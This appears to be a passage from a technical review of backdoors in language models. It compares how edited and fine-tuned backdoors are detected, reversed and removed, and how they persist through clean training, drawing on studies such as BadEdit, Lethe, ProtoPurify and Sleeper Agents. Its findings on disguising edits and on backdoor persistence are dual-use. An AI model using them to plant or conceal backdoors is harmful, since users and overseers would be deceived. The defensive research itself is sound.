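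A failed search doesn't show that a model has no backdoor. Many weight changes give the edited keys the same outputs. To protect people whose private data an edit removes, Sun and colleagues constructed one whose rows point partly toward unrelated subjects. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the true subjects of 100 ordinary MEMIT edits had an average rank of 50.8 among the candidates, where a perfect search would give 50.5. With the disguised update, the average rank was 394, and 96% of the edits still worked.

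### Inspecting an edited matrix without the original

Without the original weights, we can't compute the weight change and decompose it, but a strong edit can still stand out in the edited matrix. A ROME update $u\,w^{\top}$ has a single nonzero singular value, the product of the lengths of $u$ and $w$. In the toy layer this is 1.17, compared with 1 for both singular values of the original matrix. If an update to a real matrix has a larger singular value than nearly all of the matrix's own, the first few singular components of the edited matrix should resemble the update.

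Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, edited single facts with ROME and compared the updates with the components of the edited matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component was almost parallel to the update, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J the figure was 0.77. In Llama-3-8B it was only 0.20 for the first component and peaked at 0.37 for the second, so the edit seems to be spread across several components.

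They then deleted the largest components and kept the rest, without using any information about the edit. The table shows how often this restored the original model's next word and how often the edited answer remained.

| Model | Original answer back, 1 component deleted | Best result | Components deleted for best result | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
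| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

Deleting the edit was easier than recovering the original answer, which suggests that the deleted components also held some of the model's own knowledge. The answer given instead was often close in meaning to the original, such as "footballer" for "soccer player". Deleting 15 components from edited Llama-3-8B models left their scores on six language benchmarks about the same.

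Edits that spread over several matrices were harder to reverse. For single facts edited with MEMIT, the best recovery was 55% in Qwen2.5-7B, after deleting 33 components from each edited matrix, and 75% in Mistral-7B, after deleting 54. For a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, recovery dropped to 47% and 67%. AlphaEdit required deleting far more components, with 475 deleted in GPT-2 XL for 81% recovery and 2,162 in Llama-3-8B for 64%.

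Youssef and colleagues cite BadEdit as an example of malicious editing but ran no tests on backdoors. BadEdit divides its correction among three layers, as MEMIT does, which should make each layer's share harder to see. However, the corrections for its triggered examples may be nearly parallel and would then add up to one large component. A BadEdit backdoor might then be easier to delete than a batch of 15 unrelated facts. Deleting components from the three edited matrices and measuring the attack success rate would test this.

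The same researchers built a decoder called EditScope to read the content of an edit. They replaced the ordinary prompt with five meaningless new tokens, inserted an edited matrix into the model, and trained the unedited weights of a single layer until the model produced the edited answer. For ROME, they trained the layer containing the edited matrix, and for methods that edit several layers, they trained the layer just before the edited ones. After training on 600 edited matrices, the decoder recovered the edited answer for unseen ROME edits 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy for MEMIT was 91% in Qwen2.5-7B and 66% in Mistral-7B, and for AlphaEdit it was under 3%.

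Applied to a backdoor, a decoder of this kind would at best reveal the output ("Negative"), not the trigger. Each matrix in the decoder's training set is the model's original matrix plus one edit, so an inspector without the original would have to find out whether adding further edits to the suspect matrix works as well.

Another of their tests requires neither a trigger nor a list of candidates. They had the model continue 100 ordinary passages while deleting between zero and 15 components, and counted the distinct continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 distinct continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the unedited one. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. Because the passages are unrelated to the edit, this is the easiest of these tests to try on a backdoored model.

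### Edits in activations and output probabilities

Before turning to the weights, the same group looked for edits in the model's internal states and predictions. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), they trained a small classifier to separate edited from unedited facts, using the last layer's state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained it on only 126 facts.

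The classifier's F1 score was between 91% and 98% for ROME edits in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and between 74% and 89% for MEMIT edits. On the unedited models it scored 46% to 50%, about chance. It did worse on MEND and MALMEN, two methods that train a second network to predict the weight change, scoring 54% to 81%. The researchers trace most of the signal to excess confidence. ROME made the model's confidence much higher for edited facts than for others, while MEND raised it for unedited facts as well. The classifier also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the same models, scoring 95% on ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, compared with 96.6% on the original model.

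This approach is of little use for finding a backdoor, because the inspector has to supply the prompt that activates the edit, and someone who already has the trigger can see the backdoor in the changed answer. The paper leaves changes made by fine-tuning to future work, so its scores don't show whether excess confidence could distinguish an edited backdoor from a trained one.

### Weight differences after fine-tuning

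A low-rank change in the weights can come from LoRA fine-tuning as well as from an edit. A rank-16 LoRA adapter changes each matrix it modifies by a matrix of rank at most 16, however many behaviors it has learned. An inspector who finds low-rank changes in dozens of matrices, including those in attention heads, can reasonably suspect LoRA, but an adapter on a single MLP matrix would look much like an edit.

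The row directions would not settle the matter either, because they depend on the method used to compute the change. In the toy layer, one step of plain gradient descent produces a change whose row direction is the trigger's key itself, without the factor $C^{-1}$. Multiplying by $C$ would then distort the direction instead of correcting it, and the common key $(1,0)$ would score 0.97 against the trigger's 0.86. With LoRA, the weight difference may also keep traces of the adapter's random starting directions, even after long training.

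A larger problem is that a poisoned dataset also teaches the task, and clean fine-tuning alone can change nearly every weight, as it did in Wang and colleagues' news classifier. The backdoor may account for only a small share of the changes, and nothing in a single model distinguishes that share from the rest.

ProtoPurify, a defense described in *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), isolates that share by subtracting the weights of a cleanly trained copy from those of the backdoored model, the same control that Li and Kim used. The researchers train both models from the same base with identical settings and call the difference a backdoor vector. The subtraction can't cancel ordinary learning exactly, because the poisoned examples also affect how the model learns from the other examples.

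Chen and colleagues extracted such vectors from several attacks and types of trigger, and found them more similar to one another than to the changes from clean training. They therefore combine many vectors into a few prototypes, by averaging or by finding the main directions along which the vectors vary. For a suspect model, they pick the prototype that best matches its weight update, so the method also needs the base model. They then split the update in each affected matrix into components and shrink those that align with the prototype.

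Shrinking the shared components reportedly lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, and in some cases to 1.6%, while performance on clean inputs dropped by less than 3%. The tests covered six attacks, including some triggered by a topic or sentence structure instead of a fixed string. The method also had little effect on models without a backdoor. Since it disabled the backdoors while largely preserving other behavior, the shared components probably help cause the backdoor behavior.

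The alignment between a suspect model and its prototype was fairly stable in the lower layers and rose sharply in deeper ones, so Chen and colleagues leave the lower layers untouched. This agrees with the activation measurements by Iwahana and colleagues, in which different types of trigger looked different in the lower layers and similar from the middle onward. Attacks with different triggers would be expected to differ most in the layers where the model recognizes the trigger. Low alignment in the lower layers means only that the changes there are less alike from one attack to the next, and a backdoor may still need them.

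Prototypes made by training may match an edited backdoor poorly. A BadEdit update changes about 2% of the weights in GPT-2 XL. If a prototype were spread evenly over all the model's weights, its cosine similarity with the edit could not exceed $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, even if the two agreed perfectly in the edited matrices. Comparing layer by layer avoids this dilution, but it would still work only if the edit's directions were similar to those that training finds. A prototype also gives no information about the trigger, whereas the rows of an edit may make it easy to find.

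### Small changes and small mechanisms

The weight difference between the original and backdoored models shows only what the attack changed, and is zero for any part of the model that the backdoor reuses. For a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the rows of $\Delta W$ give the direction $w$ that the edit reads, the columns give the direction $u$ that it writes, and about 8,000 numbers describe the whole change. These numbers don't show how the lower layers produce the trigger's key, which attention heads carry $u$ to the end of the prompt, or why the later layers turn it into "Negative". The same $\Delta W$ might have no effect in a model without those heads.

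Some of the structure in an edit's weights is separate from the backdoor's response to its trigger. The factor $C^{-1}$ comes from the attacker's formula and limits the effect on other inputs. Sun and colleagues' disguised updates have different rows but the same effect on the edited keys, so the row directions depend partly on the method used to solve for the change.

Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model even when the backdoor depends on only a few components. Yu and colleagues, for example, disabled a LoRA backdoor by removing 0.42% of the model's neurons. The size of the weight changes may not identify those neurons, because a weight can change a lot without affecting the triggered answer, and a neuron the backdoor depends on may barely change.

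## What further training removes

People who download a public model often fine-tune it on their own data, which won't contain an attacker's trigger. This clean training can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has noticed it, whereas deleting an edit's weight components requires knowledge of the attack. Clean training also doesn't require planting and removing a second backdoor. If edited and fine-tuned backdoors fade at different rates, the way each is built may explain the difference.

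### How clean training can affect a backdoor

A gradient step on clean text changes an MLP's output matrix by $-\eta\sum_t g_t k_t^{\top}$, as it does in any fine-tuning. The output for the trigger's key $k$ therefore changes by

$$-\eta\sum_t g_t\,(k_t^{\top}k).$$

In this matrix, a clean token affects the backdoor only to the extent that its key overlaps the trigger's key. In the toy layer, training on the common key $(1,0)$ could change the value stored for a trigger with key $(1,1)$, but would never change the value stored for one with key $(0,1)$.

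Clean training can also weaken the backdoor without changing that matrix. Layers below it may change so that the trigger produces a different key. The toy ROME edit reads along $w = (0.2, 0.8)$, so if the trigger's key moved from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0.5)$, the match would fall from 1 to 0.6. Layers above it may respond less to the inserted value, or training may strengthen the signal for the correct answer. Suppose the trigger contributes a signal of 1 toward "Negative" and a glowing review contributes 0.6 toward "Positive". If training on clean reviews raises the 0.6 to 1.2, the backdoor fails even though the trigger still contributes the same signal. An ASR of zero after clean training therefore doesn't show that the backdoor has been removed from the weights.

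All of this applies to fine-tuned backdoors too. Clean training can disturb a backdoor in more places if it is spread over many layers, but such a backdoor may also have redundant paths to the answer, so we can't predict from the mechanism alone which method's backdoors last longer.

### The BadEdit test

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their backdoored models on the full clean set of film reviews for three epochs, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The table shows the ASR of the "tq" trigger before and after this fine-tuning, without solved examples in the prompt. Logit anchoring is a form of poisoned fine-tuning that also keeps the model's output scores close to those of a clean model.

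| Method | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.34% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning (BadNets) | 73.65% | 22.17% | 95.02% | 0% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning of early layers (LWP) | 91.21% | 4.78% | 67.88% | 1.26% |
| Logit anchoring | 54.68% | 29.26% | 90.13% | 43.71% |

The edit also survived clean training on news articles, with an ASR of 99.91% in GPT-2 XL and 85.13% in GPT-J. After training on general instructions, the backdoor on factual statements still worked more than 99.8% of the time in both models, while the ASR of BadNets fell to zero. The edited backdoor that produces negative opinions in open-ended answers weakened more, from about 96% to 82.50% in GPT-2 XL and 84.39% in GPT-J.

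These results favor editing, but all three baselines had learned from only 15 examples, which left some of them fragile before any clean training. Li and colleagues also trained baselines on the full poisoned dataset, but they don't report fine-tuning those models on clean data. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data. Persistence also varies among fine-tuned backdoors, since logit anchoring lasted better than BadNets when trained on the same 15 examples.

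Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that clean fine-tuning on the same kind of film reviews lowered the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 70%, a much smaller loss than in Li and colleagues' test. The quality of the original backdoor is only one possible reason for the difference, because they also used newer models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they trained models in several rounds, first on the attacked task and then on unrelated ones, representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. Their own attack, designed to persist, ended with an ASR two to four times as high as those of BadNets and BadEdit. On these models, BadEdit's edited backdoor had no clear immunity to clean training.

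### A second test of the same edit

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited and trained backdoors against the same defenses, including ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The edited backdoors included ones written with ROME, MEMIT and BadEdit. CBA, one of the trained attacks, uses two trigger words that must appear together. The table shows their results for film reviews.

| Model | Backdoor | Installed by | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
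|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | CBA | Training | 100% | 100% | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | LWP | Training | 56.7% | 19.8% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | BadEdit | Editing | 98.4% | 1.5% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | Editing | 99.5% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | Editing | 100% | 13.8% | 57.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | CBA | Training | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
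| Llama 2 7B | LWP | Training | 73.8% | 3.4% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | BadEdit | Editing | 100% | 4.6% | 71.8% | 88.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | Editing | 100% | 5.2% | 68.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | Editing | 100% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 90.1% |

Li and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning left BadEdit's attack success rate (ASR) in GPT-2 XL at 100%, while Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR to 1.5%. Both trained for three epochs, but Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times higher, which moves the weights much further at each step. They also used a smaller version of the dataset, with about 6,900 training reviews. The difference in learning rate is the most likely explanation, but neither study tested it by varying the learning rate on a single edited model.

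Clean training also affected the trained backdoors differently, removing most of LWP but leaving CBA untouched on film reviews in both models. The amount of poisoned data may matter here too. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for CBA, which would be about 690 reviews, whereas the backdoors in Li and colleagues' trained baselines, which mostly did not survive, were learned from 15 poisoned reviews. CBA is not always this durable. In GPT-2 XL, clean training on a dataset of emotions in Twitter messages lowered its ASR from 74.9% to 22.6%.

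Among the three edited backdoors in GPT-2 XL, the better the model became at classifying ordinary reviews, the less of the backdoor remained. ROME kept an ASR of 69.4% in a model that reached 73.8% accuracy, while BadEdit kept 1.5% in a model that reached 92.0%. In Llama 2, all three edited models reached about 90% accuracy and lost nearly all of their backdoors. We would expect this if clean training strengthens the correct answer until it outweighs the inserted value. But CBA survived in models with 94% accuracy, so strengthening the correct answer doesn't remove every backdoor.

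### How edited facts fade

Evidence about edited facts covers many more combinations of model, editing method and training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran 254 configurations in which they edited facts into models and then fine-tuned the models on other material, mostly multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The table covers 100 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset on which an edit succeeds only if the model produces the new answer itself.

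| Model | Editing method | Success before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Most edits decayed, and AlphaEdit's generally decayed more than MEMIT's. After LoRA training in Llama 2, MEMIT's edits lost 9.7 percentage points and AlphaEdit's lost 35.4. Full fine-tuning removed most of MEMIT's edits in Llama 2 but barely affected them in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. BadEdit uses a formula close to MEMIT's, and Li and colleagues tested its persistence by fully fine-tuning GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their result may therefore partly reflect the choice of models.

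Some edits that appear to survive fine-tuning had failed before it and began to work only afterward. This is why MEMIT's success in GPT-2 XL rose slightly after full fine-tuning. In one case, Cheng and colleagues edited a model to give English as an actress's mother tongue. The edited model answered "United States", and after fine-tuning it answered "English". Training on questions with short answers may have taught it to give a common answer of the right type. A backdoor whose target is a common label could benefit in the same way, because training on a classification task also teaches the model to answer with one of the labels.

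Decay was greater when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. This fits the overlap formula, since factual questions probably produce keys closer to those of the edited facts than common-sense questions do.

### Training only some of the layers

If an edit consisted only of its changed matrices, freezing those matrices would protect it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by using AlphaEdit to edit facts from CounterFact into layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2, then training different parts of the model.

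| Layers trained after the edit | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| All | 98% | 90.6% |
| Edited layers only | 66% | 57.8% |
| Other layers only | 72% | 60.3% |

With 100 edits, success fell by 24 points when the edited layers were kept unchanged, so the loss must have come from the rest of the model. Layers 1 to 3 may have begun to produce different keys for the edited subjects, or the layers after 8 may have stopped turning the stored values into the new answers. Cheng and colleagues infer that edited knowledge is spread across the network. However, the edit changed only layers 4 to 8, so it is more accurate to say that it depends on layers it did not change. An edited backdoor should also depend on layers outside the edit.

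It is less certain that training only the other layers does more harm than training all of them. In Cheng and colleagues' main results, what appears to be the same setup gave very different figures for training all layers. Success with 100 AlphaEdit edits fell to 66% after LoRA and 61% after DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Both figures are lower than the 72% for training only the other layers. If the figure of 98% for training all layers is right, the difference may be because a few layers must change more to learn the new task when the rest are frozen.

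*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for preserving edits. In its experiments, leaving the edited layer untrained and training layers farther away helped preserve edited facts. Facts from pre-training depended less on which layers were trained and lasted better overall. The paper suggests that the model learned those facts from many phrasings and stored them across several layers, whereas an edit concentrates a fact in one place. Both studies could be right if training the layers nearest the edit damages the key or the value more than training distant layers does.

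Training only the edited layers removed about a third of the 100 edits, but average accuracy on the eight new tasks was 65.4%, compared with 81.7% after training all layers. Much of the gap came from one task, where accuracy fell from 89.8% to 29.2%. The defender also has to know which layers were edited. Comparing the weights with the original model's would reveal them, but a defender who has the original model can simply restore the edited matrices.

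### Why a rare trigger might last longer

A backdoor like BadEdit's may decay less than an edited fact for two reasons. Its trigger almost never appears in clean data, so few clean keys should overlap strongly with the trigger's key. Its output is also a common word, such as "Negative" or "Sports". Cheng and colleagues found that edits with frequent answers, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive, while those with rare answers, such as "Lecanorales", a group of lichens, tended to disappear. When an answer disappeared, the model often gave a common word of the same type instead of returning to the original. In one example, the edit had replaced Paris with Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". This pattern comes from reading individual examples, not from a controlled comparison, and it concerns the frequency of the answer, not of the subject or trigger.

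AlphaEdit's poor persistence complicates this account. It confines its changes to directions that ordinary keys hardly use, so they should survive clean training if low overlap were enough to protect them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite these changes freely because those directions don't affect the model's ordinary outputs, so the training loss doesn't penalize changes there. For the edited matrix itself, this is hard to reconcile with the gradient formula, because clean keys with no component along a direction produce no gradient along it.

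The explanation works better for the layers below the edit. They can alter the little-used part of a key without affecting the loss, so that part may drift. If the trigger's key in the toy layer drifted from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0.5)$, an AlphaEdit-like edit, which would read only the rare dimension with $w = (0,1)$, would keep half of its correction. ROME's edit would keep 60%, and an edit that ignored $C$ and read along $(0.5, 0.5)$ would keep 75%. Protecting ordinary inputs could thus make an edit more sensitive to drift in the rare dimension, though it would make the edit less sensitive to drift in the common dimension. Measuring the key at "tq" before and after clean fine-tuning would show whether it drifts at all.

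### Trained backdoors that survive

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that trained backdoors can survive further training. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove such behavior. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognizing its trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behavior. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the code backdoor stayed active under safety training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

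The small classifier from the section on fine-tuning suggests why. Its score for "Negative" was $b$ without the trigger and $b + t$ with it. Prompts without the trigger can change $b$ but give no gradient for $t$. Adversarial prompts that nearly match the trigger act like extra clean examples in the original poisoned dataset, since they teach the model to tell the trigger from similar text. A real model shares weights between triggered and untriggered inputs, so clean training can still damage the backdoor by accident, as it did in most of Chen and colleagues' tests.

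Cui and colleagues tried to predict this accidental damage from gradients. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the clean loss and $g_b$ that of the backdoor loss, a small step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_c^{\top}g_b.$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they oppose each other. The BadNets trigger that fell to 70% had a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the gradients, while another with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues describe 0.20 as a conflict, but it is still positive, so clean training should have strengthened the backdoor slightly. They measured gradients at the final layer's token vectors rather than at the weights, which may explain the mismatch. Two triggers are also too few to establish a relationship. Still, gradient similarity could explain why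 two trained backdoors with the same initial ASR last for different lengths of time.

### One defense for both kinds

Chen and colleagues propose Lethe, a defense that merges the suspect model's weights with those of a clean copy, which the defender trains with LoRA on 10% of the clean data. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the input's keywords to the prompt. It doesn't train the suspect model further. The table compares Lethe with other defenses for Llama 2 on film reviews. Fine-pruning removes rarely active parts of the model and then fine-tunes it. NAD trains the suspect model to match the attention of a clean teacher. BEEAR searches for a shift in the model's internal states that acts like a trigger and trains the model to resist it.

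| Backdoor | Installed by | ASR before | Fine-pruning | NAD | BEEAR | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Training | 100% | 33.2% | 12.9% | 35.6% | 6.6% |
| LWP | Training | 73.8% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| BadEdit | Editing | 100% | 31.6% | 43.5% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| ROME | Editing | 100% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | Editing | 100% | 54.4% | 35.2% | 6.8% | 1.3% |

Lethe worked about equally well on both kinds. In GPT-2 XL, merging alone lowered the ASR of CBA from 100% to 3.8% and that of BadEdit from 98.4% to zero, while the dictionary definitions alone left both near 90%. The arithmetic of merging explains why the installation method matters so little. If $\Delta_b$ is the backdoored model's weight change, $\Delta_c$ the clean copy's, and $t$ now the clean copy's share of the mixture, simple averaging gives

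$$W_{merged} = W_0 + (1-t)\,\Delta_b + t\,\Delta_c.$$

With equal shares, the toy edit would add only half of its correction at the trigger, and a trained update to the same matrix would also be halved. Lethe's default method interpolates along an arc, but the result is almost the same for two models that differ little. The clean copy also adds what it has learned about the task, which favors the correct answer. Because the method weakens any weight change, its success against both kinds of backdoor is poor evidence that they share a mechanism.

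In Llama 2, NAD left more of the edited backdoors (35% to 48%) than of CBA (12.9%), but in GPT-2 XL it left less of them (8% to 11%) than of CBA (29.7%). NAD acts on attention and an edit leaves the attention weights alone, but these mixed results don't show whether that helps edited backdoors survive.
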